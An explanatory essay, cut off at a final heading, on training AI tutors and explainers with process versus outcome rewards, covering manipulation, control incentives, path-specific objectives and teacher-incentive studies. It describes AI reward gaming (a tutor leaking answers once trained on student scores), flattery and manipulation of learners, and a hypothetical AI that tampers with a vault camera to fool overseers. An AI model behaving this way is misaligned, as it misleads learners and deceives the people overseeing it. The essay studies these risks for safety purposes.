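# Rewarding an AI for How It Explains Instead of What the Learner Ends Up Believing

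## What does it mean to reward an AI for explaining?

AI systems already explain things to people, such as long division to a child or a failed test to a programmer. To train a system to explain better, developers need a way to score its explanations. They can measure what the learner knows or believes afterwards, or they can have someone read the explanation and judge whether it is sound. Training pushes a system towards whatever raises its score, and a score based on the learner can rise even when the teaching is poor or dishonest, because people change their minds for bad reasons as well as good ones.

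The training method is reinforcement learning. A system produces an output, some procedure gives that output a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle often repeats many thousands of times. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by comparing an answer with a key. Where no key exists, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Either way, the algorithm has access to the reward but not to the developers' intentions, so it can reinforce outputs they didn't want.

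### Fractions and a bridge

How badly a score can go wrong depends a lot on whether anyone can check the answer. For example, a ten-year-old learning to add fractions with an AI tutor might think that 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5, because she adds the tops and then the bottoms. The correct answer is 5/6, which she can check with her teacher, her textbook or a calculator.

Now suppose a safety inspector has to decide whether to approve a kind of bridge that nobody has built before. The AI that designed it is also explaining to her why it will hold. The simulations are too detailed for her to follow, and the events that would settle the question, a hundred-year storm or thirty years of metal fatigue, have not happened yet. Other engineers have opinions about the design, but none of them knows whether it will hold.

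In both cases the AI is the explainer, the person it informs is the learner, and the person or program that gives the score is the judge. Sometimes the learner is also the judge.

An **end-state reward** is a training reward that developers compute from the learner's condition after the explanation: a test score, a stated belief, a rating of how well she thinks she understands. For the fractions tutor the rule could be

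reward = (problems right after the lesson) − (problems right before it)

with ten fresh problems each time. A pupil who goes from two right to eight earns the tutor 6. The tutor might still find a cheap way to raise that number, say by drilling a trick that works on those ten problems and no others, but the marks themselves rest on arithmetic.

The inspector could answer ten questions about how the bridge design behaves, such as what happens to the deck if one cable snaps, and a senior engineer could mark her answers out of ten. The rule looks much the same, but the engineer has no answer key, so he marks against his own beliefs. A 9 means that the inspector now mostly agrees with him. If they share a misconception, an explainer that leaves it uncorrected gets a higher reward than one that corrects it.

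A **process reward** is a training reward that developers compute from the explanation itself, without measuring its effect on the learner. A judge of the fractions tutor could read the transcript, give one point for each correct step and subtract three if the tutor hands over the solution. For the bridge, a second engineer could give one point for each claim that comes with a calculation she can rerun and subtract one for each unsupported claim. The scores don't depend on whether the pupil passes Friday's test or the inspector ends up convinced.

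In the bridge case, a process reward still involves opinion. The second engineer can rerun a calculation, but she can't be sure it was the right one to run, and a confident tone may sway her. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) discusses the observation that language models often seem authoritative when they are wrong, and suggests this may be because the tone fooled the people who rated outputs during training. But a process reward does remove the direct reward for the learner's final belief.

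### Which influence counts as manipulation

An end-state reward rewards an AI for influencing the learner. Pupils want their tutors to influence them, so influence alone can't be the objection. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. Its reward gives it an incentive to change students' beliefs, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. So we need a separate definition of objectionable influence.

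There is no agreed definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues arrange the existing proposals along four axes: incentive (whether influencing people raises the system's reward in training), intent (whether the system behaves as though it were planning for that effect), covertness (how unaware the person is of the influence) and harm. They find difficulties with every axis. Philosophers who study manipulation between humans haven't agreed on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure, and each has trouble accounting for something that people ordinarily call manipulation. For example, neither trickery nor hidden influence covers nagging, because a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Some philosophers have given up on a strict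 definition.

A workable definition of **manipulation** in explanations is influence on a person's beliefs or choices that works by something other than the real strength of the reasons given. This covers both tricks and nagging, and it is close to a family of views in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on which manipulation interferes with a person's response to reasons. The philosopher Claudia Mills expressed the underlying idea when she wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers".

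The definition leaves out all four axes, for different reasons. Incentive is a property of the training set-up, not of any one conversation, and researchers study it separately as "control incentives". Including harm would require deciding which changes of mind are good for people, which Carroll and colleagues expect to be politically fraught. They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, and would call open influence coercion if the person doesn't assent to it, but the example of the nagging teenager makes that hard to accept. There is no agreed way to measure intent in a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps the ones that sell more. It could easily end up with designs that we would call manipulative if a person had picked them, even if no part of it intends anything. Reinforcement learning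 works in a similar way.

To test the definition, suppose the explainer tells the inspector that an engineer of her calibre will see that the design is sound. Flattered, she signs, and the bridge stands for a century. Her belief is true and nobody is harmed, but the explainer has still manipulated her, because the compliment has no bearing on whether the design is sound. On Massimo Renzo's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a manipulated person may do what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason. This matters in practice because the compliment would have worked just as well for a bad bridge. Language models can flatter too. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), agents instructed to lead users to worse decisions did so, in one conversation by first complimenting the user's father. Because the agents were following instructions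 and the users were simulated, the experiment is evidence that models can use flattery this way, but not of what a reward would lead them to do.

Suppose the explainer relies on a published fatigue figure for the steel that is wrong because a laboratory made a mistake. The inspector follows the argument, looks the figure up, and reaches a false conclusion. The explainer hasn't manipulated her, because the reasons were strong on the evidence anyone had, and their strength persuaded her. "Real strength" therefore has to mean support from the available evidence, whether or not the conclusion is true.

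A slip in the explainer's own reasoning is harder to classify. Philosophers disagree on a related question. Mills counts a bad reason as manipulative when the influencer knows it is bad, while Jason Hanna asks whether it is in fact bad. It's unclear what it would mean for an AI in training to "know" this, so repetition is a more usable test. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that is still exploring may do something covert and harmful once, by accident, and that it seems wrong to call this manipulation. A slip that appears once is an error, but if it happens to persuade inspectors and training keeps reinforcing it for that reason, it has become one of Mills's levers.

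Every good teacher simplifies. The tutor tells the pupil to picture a pizza cut into six slices, where a half is three slices, a third is two, and together they make five sixths. The picture doesn't work well for negative fractions, and the tutor doesn't mention this. But the simplification isn't manipulation, because the picture gives a true reason why the denominators have to match before the pupil adds the numerators, and she would still accept that reason if she later learned everything the tutor had skipped.

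Leaving things out can mislead even when every sentence is true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions real, recent plane crashes to keep another person from flying. An explainer that describes nine wind tests the bridge model passed, and omits the one it failed, is doing the same. We can judge an omission by whether the argument would still persuade the learner once they heard what was missing. Any maths teacher can judge that for the pizza example, but the bridge example requires someone who knows about the tenth test.

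The definition is broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to lungs, which may tell a smoker nothing new, probably count as manipulation under it, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that they are manipulative. The definition also leaves open whether a given act was wrong. If a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up a career for her, people can agree that it was manipulation and still disagree about whether it was wrong.

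### Why reward understanding at all

Despite these risks, work on a different problem gives developers a reason to consider learners' minds in training. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could get an AI to tell them what it knows. In their example, an AI runs the machinery of a vault that guards a diamond. It searches over sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each sequence, and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best by human standards. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and its video would still look perfect.

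The natural fix is to train the AI to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?", using cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different systems would do equally well in that training. One reports what the AI has worked out about the vault, and the other reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match on easy cases, but if people label any case wrongly, the system that imitates them scores higher, for the same reason that matching the senior engineer's misconceptions is rewarded in the bridge case.

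Christiano and colleagues consider having AI assistants help humans learn new things about the world, so that humans can label harder cases correctly and the imitator becomes easier to detect. An inspector who understands metal fatigue can check claims that she would otherwise have to take on trust, which makes the bridge case somewhat more like the fractions case. This is a good reason to want AI systems that produce understanding, and rewarding them for it is the direct way to get them.

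Christiano and colleagues then argue against their own remedy. A neural network may learn from data more efficiently than humans can, even when AI speeds up human learning. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does, and think it very plausible that the explaining model would cost much more to train. So they turn to scoring understanding by prediction. They would search for the change in a person's picture of the world that lets that person, with AI help, best predict what happens next. This is close to an end-state reward, and it can be checked against facts. For instance, an inspector could predict strain readings from bridges that already exist. But the picture that predicts best may not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it could predict the video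 without knowing how to say whether the diamond was there.

These objections are theoretical. They come from a game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other looks for a plausible case where it would fail. One such case is enough to reject the strategy. The objections therefore mean that rewarding understanding isn't guaranteed to work, but they aren't evidence that it would fail with an actual inspector.

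An appendix on subtle manipulation is more closely related to explaining. From honest answers to plain factual questions, a person would learn that the diamond is gone, but not that someone had persuaded her to change her mind. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advert chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes his time to making them. He can review his own thinking and notice nothing wrong. The advert would rate as a success on any score based on his final opinion.

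They suggest two tentative defences. One separates the person who evaluates an outcome from the people who live in it, so that an AI gains nothing by making those people easy to please. The other relies on manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it. Before he sees an advert, the viewer doesn't care which of many it is. Nearly all the versions of him who saw a different one would think the paperclip plan a bad idea, so the judgement of the version who likes it is suspect, even if nobody can say how the advert worked.

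Christiano and colleagues note that this averaging would favour madness if people slowly went mad in almost every atmosphere except the ordinary one. They would correct for this by giving extra weight to the conditions humans are adapted to. Teaching raises a similar problem, which that correction doesn't obviously solve. Nine lessons out of ten might leave the pupil still adding the tops and the bottoms, and the tenth, whose result differs from the rest, might be the only good one.

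## When does a reward give an AI a reason to influence what a learner thinks?

A successful lesson changes what the learner thinks, however the AI tutor is rewarded. But the tutor gains from that change only under some rewards. Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford have developed a way to identify those rewards from a diagram of the training set-up.

### Nodes and arrows

The drawing is a **causal influence diagram**, in which an arrow from one labelled node to another means that changing the first can change the second. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses three types of node. A decision node stands for something the AI chooses, such as the text of its explanation. A utility node stands for the quantity that training pushes up, which here is the reward. Chance nodes stand for the other relevant variables, such as the pupil's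 answers on a test. An arrow into a decision node means that the AI knows the value of the node it comes from when it chooses.

With an end-state reward, the main part of the diagram for the fractions lesson is

explanation → pupil's mind → test answers → reward

What the pupil knew beforehand is another chance node. It has an arrow into her mind and, if the tutor has seen her homework, an arrow into the explanation. With a process reward, the explanation has two separate effects:

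explanation → judge's opinion of the text → reward

explanation → pupil's mind

The pupil still learns something, but no arrow leads from her mind to the reward.

An AI has a **control incentive** over a variable if it could score higher by influencing that variable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this idea formally and proves a simple test for it. A causal diagram allows a control incentive over a variable X if and only if some route along the arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the reward. An end-state reward therefore allows a control incentive over the pupil's mind. A process reward allows one over the judge's opinion instead, so it allows one over the pupil's mind only if she is also the judge.

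The test is better at ruling incentives out than at finding them. A route shows that an incentive is possible, but the diagram has no numbers, so it can't show whether the incentive is strong, weak or absent. If there is no route, there is no control incentive, provided the diagram is right, and diagrams are easy to get wrong. For example, if the judge reads the whole transcript, including the pupil's "oh, now I get it!", what the pupil thinks affects the judge's opinion, and the diagram needs another arrow. In a long lesson, the tutor's first explanation also changes what the pupil asks next, and so the reward the tutor can get later. Rewarding each step only for itself is an attempt to close that route.

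The 2019 paper used a broader notion that counted anything the AI would benefit from changing. For example, the tutor's score would go up if the pupil had slept well the night before, but the tutor can't control that. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised the older notion for including events an agent can't bring about. The newer test leaves them out because the route has to start at the AI's own decision.

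### A shortcut for adding fractions

Suppose the pupil takes a ten-question test after the lesson, and eight of the questions add two fractions that both have a 1 on top, like 1/2 + 1/3. For these, she can add the bottoms to get the new top and multiply the bottoms to get the new bottom, which correctly gives 5/6. A tutor could teach her this shortcut and tell her that it works for all fractions. That is false, since it turns 2/3 + 1/4 into 7/12 instead of 11/12, but she still gets eight questions right. If the tutor instead teaches her to find a common denominator, she has more steps to remember, makes three mistakes and gets seven right. A judge who reads both explanations notices the false claim and marks the first one down.

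| Explanation | Pupil's test score | Judge's score for the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The misleading explanation scores higher under the end-state reward. The honest one scores higher under the process reward, and also under a weighted average of the two rewards if the end-state reward has less than five sixths of the weight.

The same numbers show how the formal definition works. Everitt and colleagues take the best policy for a given reward and imagine changing X alone, to the value X′ that it would have had under some other decision. There is a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy,

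E[U(X′)] ≠ E[U]

where U is the reward and E is the expected value. Under the end-state reward, the best policy is to mislead, which earns 0.8. If the pupil's mind were instead as the honest lesson would have left it, the reward would be 0.7. The numbers differ, so the tutor has a control incentive over her mind. Under the process reward, the best policy earns 0.9, and swapping the pupil's mind for a different one leaves the reward at 0.9. Swapping the judge's opinion for the one he would have formed of the misleading text lowers it to 0.4, so the tutor has a control incentive over the judge.

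These numbers are made up, and others would give different winners. If the judge didn't spot the false claim, he might give the shortcut 0.95, and the process reward would select it. If the test had no fractions with a 1 on top, the shortcut would score zero, and the end-state reward would select the honest lesson. The tutor would still have a control incentive over the pupil's mind in that second case, and that incentive would be why it taught her properly. So a control incentive isn't bad in itself, but it is dangerous when bad ways of changing a mind score well and nobody can write a test that catches them.

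### Scoring as if the mind had stayed put

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on a website, have a similar problem. If developers reward a recommender for clicks, it can get more of them by showing people posts that make their tastes more predictable. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of what the user liked at the start. Changing the user's opinions then no longer increases the reward, but the recommender still has a reason to offer posts that people want. They warn that the model must predict only what the original user would click on. If it also predicts how earlier posts have changed her, the recommender again has a reason to influence her opinions.

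In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this into a general method. They call part of the world **delicate** if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to say what we want for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Political beliefs might be an example. Ranking people's beliefs from good to bad could be unethical, and even where a ranking makes sense, we might not trust the designers to write it down.

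Their method is to train the AI on a **path-specific objective**, which counts only the effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate part. Leaving out a constant, the objective for an action a is

score(a) = U(a, π, Z₀)

Here π is the policy the AI will follow afterwards, and Z₀ is how the delicate part would have developed if the AI had taken some default action instead. Developers calculate the reward as if the AI had taken the action but the delicate part had developed as it would have under the default.

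They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him to get the larger reward. If the developers treat his position as delicate and calculate every reward as though he were still on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing him and goes the long way round. If he falls in by accident, though, the agent will take the short way. Similarly, a tutor could slow down for a pupil who arrives in a bad mood without gaining anything from putting her in one.

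Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on simulated recommenders. At each step, the recommenders chose topics for a sample of users and earned a reward for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal and appeared more often, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst. The researchers treated tastes as delicate but not loyalty, since there is nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. To choose which recommenders to copy, they calculated scores as if tastes had stayed at their starting point, developed under random recommendations, or followed a simple rule. All three versions slowed the drift in tastes with little loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as fast as before.

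However, tastes still drifted, even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method makes an AI safe only if the delicate part is also **stable**, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Their own simulation was not stable, and they don't know how to prove that a system is stable.

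The score is also hard to calculate. Suppose a lesson changes what a pupil writes in her exercise book, and the book later affects both her confidence and her test answers. If confidence is delicate, developers need to know how she would do on the test with the book she has now and the confidence she would have had with a different book. No experiment can show them that, because she can't have had both books. Farquhar and colleagues state the general result that, apart from effects within a single step, experiments can't identify the path-specific effects their method needs. Developers have to calculate them in a simulation or add assumptions about how the parts fit together. An inaccurate estimate still removes the control incentive, as long as the estimated Z₀ doesn't depend on what the AI does, but it may train the AI towards the wrong thing.

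### Why this is harder for a tutor

A recommender can please people without changing them, because they already have tastes, but a tutor's explanations can raise a pupil's test score only by changing what she thinks. If developers treat her whole mind as delicate, and the default is no lesson, they have to score every explanation as though she had learned nothing. If she would have got two questions right without a lesson, the honest explanation and the misleading one both earn 0.2, so the reward can't train the tutor to prefer either one. The tutor could earn more only by bypassing her mind, for example by typing the answers into her test.

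Rewarding a system for accurate predictions gives it an incentive to influence the world. If people believe its prediction that a company will go bankrupt, for example, investors may flee and make the prediction come true. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues describes a remedy called a counterfactual oracle, which tosses a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later scores it against what happened. The system is therefore never rewarded for an answer that anyone has read. This works for predictions, but it runs into the same difficulty with explanations, because an explanation can't improve a pupil's test score if she hasn't read it.

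Developers could avoid this incentive by rewarding the text of the explanation, which is the process reward again. This provides a training signal because a judge can tell a good explanation from a bad one before any pupil sees it. But a judge who marks only the text can't tell whether the pupil got lost after the second line. Developers could replace the judge with a model that predicts how well pupils would do after reading the text. That would remove the control incentive over the actual pupil, but if pupils score 0.8 after the misleading shortcut and 0.7 after the honest lesson, an accurate model would predict those scores, and the tutor would still learn to write the shortcut. So it matters what the judge looks for, as well as whether the reward depends on what the actual learner thinks.

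The other option is to treat parts of the learner's mind differently. Developers could let the tutor earn reward by changing what the learner knows about the subject, but treat her trust, mood and values as "delicate", meaning that the tutor should have no incentive to influence them. The method of Farquhar and colleagues allows this, since it already separated tastes from loyalty.

In the bridge case, suppose developers reward the explainer for the inspector's confidence in the design, and her confidence is the sum of her understanding and her trust in the explainer. If the explainer gives her calculations to rerun, her confidence is 0.7, with 0.6 from understanding and 0.1 from trust. If it flatters her, her confidence is 0.8, with 0.3 from understanding and 0.5 from trust, so flattery earns the higher ordinary reward. If developers instead calculate the score using the trust she would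 have had without any conversation, say 0.1, the calculations still earn 0.7 but flattery earns 0.4.

I think this is the more promising idea for flattery, but it does nothing about the fractions shortcut.

The shortcut raises the test score only by changing what the pupil believes about fractions, which is the part of her mind the tutor is supposed to change. Separating that part from the rest of her mind protects her from being charmed into an answer, but not from being taught something false about the subject.

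It also discourages some good teaching. A pupil who has decided she is bad at maths may need encouragement more than another worked example, but a tutor that isn't rewarded for effects that come through her mood has no reason to encourage her. The division can be hard to draw. When the inspector accepts a fatigue figure she cannot check, her belief about the steel is partly a belief about the explainer. Farquhar and colleagues list this sort of difficulty among the limits of their method: it is unclear how to divide the world into nodes, beliefs are hard to observe, and deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice.

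### Influence without an incentive

Removing a control incentive doesn't remove the influence. In the fractions example, the process reward gives the tutor no control incentive over the pupil's mind, but every explanation still changes what she thinks. Everitt and colleagues say that their definition of a control incentive ignores side effects, even ones that every optimal policy would have. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention with the same graphical criteria, so removing the control incentive also rules out intended influence in that sense, though the pupil may be no better off.

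Farquhar and colleagues cite an argument by Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), that an AI with no incentive to control something might still systematically influence it as a side effect, if it is statistically related to the reward. For example, judges may prefer explanations that sound complete, and these may leave learners too sure of themselves. Training would then make learners overconfident, even though their confidence was not part of the reward. The diagram can't show whether this happens, so experiments are needed to find out.

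### Penalising the change

An alternative approach is to measure how much people change and subtract that from the reward. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to predict how users' tastes would develop under a new recommender. They compare this prediction with "safe shifts", changes that they trust not to be much of a problem. A safe shift could be no change at all, or it could be the change that would happen under random recommendations, which they call the natural shift.

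Their reward adds up three numbers: how engaging the chosen items are given the user's current tastes, how engaging they would be given her initial tastes, and how engaging they would be given the tastes she would have developed naturally. A recommender that turns her into a different person does well on the first number and badly on the other two. In simulations with full knowledge of how users change, the results were:

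| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked, but engagement fell by about 30%, which is more than the "slight" expense the paper describes. The improvement in the other two columns is also less surprising than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained on them. In a harder test, the researchers trained the recommender only on the model's predictions and then scored it on the simulated users' real tastes. The three numbers added up to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. So the penalty can still work when the model makes some errors, at least for simulated users in a setting designed to reward manipulation.

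Unlike a path-specific objective, a penalty counts changes that nobody was aiming for, such as the drift in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation. But if the safe shift is whatever would happen without a lesson, learning to add fractions counts as a deviation, and a better lesson brings a bigger penalty. Developers could instead define the safe shift as the changes that good human teachers produce. That seems feasible for fractions, though it would penalise a tutor for teaching something better than those teachers do. For the new bridge, nobody knows what a good change in the inspector's beliefs would look like. Developers could also penalise only changes in trust or mood, but that requires the same division of the mind as before, and the penalty would again miss the shortcut.

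The deeper problem is whose standards to use when the person doing the evaluating changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI whose actions can change a person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. She evaluates the same action differently in each state. Under the paper's definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes the person compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. This is broader than a control incentive, because a process reward that always selects some effective lesson would count even though no arrow leads from the pupil's mind to the reward.

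"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and finds that each one either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. Suppose an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He hates this at first and rates it −100, but once converted, he rates each further conspiracy +100. If the AI maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step, converting him produces a positive total by the third step. Maximising only his final opinion is worse, because it ignores his original objection.

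Using the initial opinion avoids that, but it can lock people into the views they started with. This would be especially bad in teaching. The pupil who thinks 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5 would initially give full marks to a tutor that agreed with her. Using the initial opinion also doesn't always prevent influence. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it, so an AI that serves his initial wishes pushes him into becoming someone who regrets them.

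One of the objectives Carroll and colleagues propose can allow welcome influence, such as teaching. It permits only policies that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI, and then picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. A fractions lesson could pass if the pupil wants to get sums right both before and after it. In many of their examples, though, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The bridge could easily be such a case, because an inspector who believes the design is sound would welcome an explanation that gets it approved, while one who believes the bridge will collapse would think the same explanation dangerous.

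## What happens when teachers are rewarded for test results?

Some school systems reward teachers for their pupils' test scores. This is an end-state reward where both the teacher and the learner are human, and economists have studied how teachers respond to it. More recently, researchers have trained AI tutors with a similar reward and found some of the same problems.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the basic worry in 1991. Most jobs have several parts, and an employer can usually measure only some of them. Suppose a teacher has ten spare hours a week, which she can spend drilling pupils for an exam or getting them to explain why a method works. If she earns a bonus for exam results, she might spend less time on the explaining. As Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) summarise the theory, though, the bonus could also encourage her to do more of both, if pupils who can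 explain a method do better in the exam. The effect depends on whether the two kinds of work compete or support each other, which researchers need experiments to find out.

### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied one such experiment. In 1998 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 western Kenyan primary schools, which it had picked at random from a list of 100. It awarded some prizes for a school's high average score in the district exams and others for improvement in that average. Prizes were worth between 21% and 43% of a typical teacher's monthly salary, and the best was a suit worth about $51. Of the 50 schools, 24 won a prize.

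The charity anticipated that teachers could raise the average by getting weak pupils to drop out. So it counted every pupil enrolled at the start, and gave anyone who missed the exam 15 out of 100 in most subjects and zero in English.

By the second year, the score that decided the prizes was 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools than in the other 50. (A rise of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 54th percentile.) But about two thirds of the increase came from more pupils sitting the exam. The share who sat it rose by 7 percentage points, while the dropout rate stayed about the same. Averaged over seven subjects, an absent pupil counted as about 13 marks, and a typical pupil who turned up got 38. The rule for counting absent pupils blocked one easy way of raising the score, but it also let schools gain about 25 marks for each extra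 pupil who sat the exam, even if nobody had taught that pupil anything new.

The other third came from higher marks, and at least some of that seems to be exam technique. The charity also set its own exam, which didn't count towards the prizes and in the second year was mostly fill-in-the-blank questions. Glewwe and colleagues estimate that the programme's effect on that exam was close to zero. Prize schools held more exam preparation sessions, where teachers tell pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank, and their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on the other kind. Teachers missed about a fifth of school days before the programme, and the prizes didn't change that. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they were setting more homework, but the pupils' reports showed no difference. A year after the prizes stopped, prize schools no longer did better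 on the prize formula.

The estimates are imprecise enough that the difference between the two exams could be chance. Nothing the researchers measured got clearly worse, so the trial doesn't show that exam preparation displaced better teaching. It mostly shows that the reward raised exam scores and did little else. In a similar trial in India, scores also rose on unfamiliar questions meant to test understanding, and in subjects that earned teachers nothing. Glewwe and colleagues can't tell whether the trials differed because of the country, the measurements or the reward scheme. One possibility they suggest is that small prizes shared across a school encourage shortcuts, while larger rewards for individual teachers might make real teaching worth the effort.

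### Altered answers in Chicago

A teacher can also raise scores without involving the pupils. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in more than 35,000 Chicago classrooms. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and then barely rose, or fell, the next, since pupils who hadn't learned the material couldn't repeat the result. They also checked for suspicious patterns of answers, such as a group of weak pupils all giving the same correct answers to the hardest questions. Each sign can have an innocent cause, but the two rarely occur together without cheating. On this basis, Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms each year.

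In 2002 the school district let the researchers check their method. A few weeks after the normal exam, it retested more than 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The classes that looked most suspicious had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, about twice the district average of 14.3. On the retest, their gain fell to 12.6. Classes with large gains and no odd answers had gained 20.6 points, which rose slightly to 21.1 on the retest. So the method can distinguish cheating from good teaching, at least in clear cases, but it misses many milder cases of cheating. When the researchers changed six answers for half of a class on real answer sheets, they detected fewer than 60% of the cases.

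Cheating also increased with the stakes. In 1996, Chicago began putting schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils in some grades who scored below a minimum. By the strictest definition, about 1.1% of classes showed signs of cheating on a given subject test. Jacob and Levitt estimate that in classes well below average, probation raised this rate by 0.43 percentage points and the rule on holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65. Average and stronger classes showed no increase. Cheating was rarer where it was more difficult, such as in mixed-grade rooms where pupils in different grades took different exams at the same time.

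Most teachers didn't cheat, even when cheating would have helped them. They had reasons not to that were separate from the bonus, such as professional pride and the fear of losing their jobs. Developers can't assume that an AI tutor has similar reasons, and training gives it many more attempts than a teacher gets to find what raises the score.

### An AI tutor that gives the answer away

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor another language model in maths. The tutor had seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The "student" was an eight-billion-parameter model that the researchers kept fixed throughout. The two discussed a problem for up to 16 turns. The student then tried the same problem eight times, with the whole conversation in front of it. Meanwhile, a third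 model read the dialogue several times and accepted or rejected the teaching. The reward was

reward = share of the eight attempts that are right − λ (if any judgement is a rejection)

where λ is a penalty that the researchers choose.

This mixes an end-state reward with a process reward, and λ decides which one wins. Suppose that a tutor states the answer, the student gets all eight attempts right, and the judge rejects the dialogue. The reward is 1 − λ. If the tutor only gives hints, and the student gets three attempts right, the reward is 0.375. Giving the answer away therefore pays when λ is less than 0.625. **Answer handover** is a tutor's giving the solution away, outright or by leaving only trivial work such as "2 + 3 = ?". The researchers call it leaking, and a separate model that played no part in training measured how often it happened:

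| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Dialogues with handover |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Fixed penalty | 12.6 | 5.3% |
| Fixed penalty, solve rate removed | 7.6 | 3.4% |

With no penalty, training tripled the rate of handover, and the measured "learning" rose with it. With a large penalty, handover became rare, and the student still improved more than with the untrained tutor. The trend isn't perfectly smooth (a penalty of 0.75, for example, gave less handover than 1.0), so small differences between rows probably don't mean much.

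The last two rows come from a stricter version, in which a rejected dialogue earns −λ, here −1, however well the student does afterwards. In the last row, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also removed the solve rate from the reward, so the tutor's score came from the judge and not from the student's results, which is close to a pure process reward. The student improved by 7.6 points, compared with 12.6 when the solve rate was included and 11.3 with the untrained tutor. Some of the 11.3 points came from copied answers, so that comparison is a little unfair. But handover was about equally rare in the last two rows, so copying probably doesn't explain the gap between 7.6 and 12.6. An independent score for teaching quality also fell slightly, from 4.2 to 3.9. This is only one pair of trained models, but it suggests that the student's results contained information about good teaching that the judge's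 scores lacked.

One of the paper's examples shows what that information might be. In a math problem, someone means to press the x² key on a calculator, presses the √x key by mistake, and gets 9. The problem asks what the answer should have been. The number typed in must have been 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor, trained with λ = 0.75, tells the student that the number typed in must be 9² and asks for its value. When the student replies "81", the tutor wrongly confirms this as the answer to the whole problem. It adds that it isn't giving the answer away, asks the question again, and congratulates the student on repeating "81". The paper presents this as an example of good teaching. Its example of bad teaching, from a different model on the same problem, gives the student the whole solution but ends with the right number.

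The judge's instructions covered handover, length, tone and realism, but not whether the maths was correct. The solve rate would have exposed the error, because a student who writes 81 gets no marks. When there is an answer key, an end-state reward can therefore protect the learner from false teaching that a carelessly designed process reward fails to penalise.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

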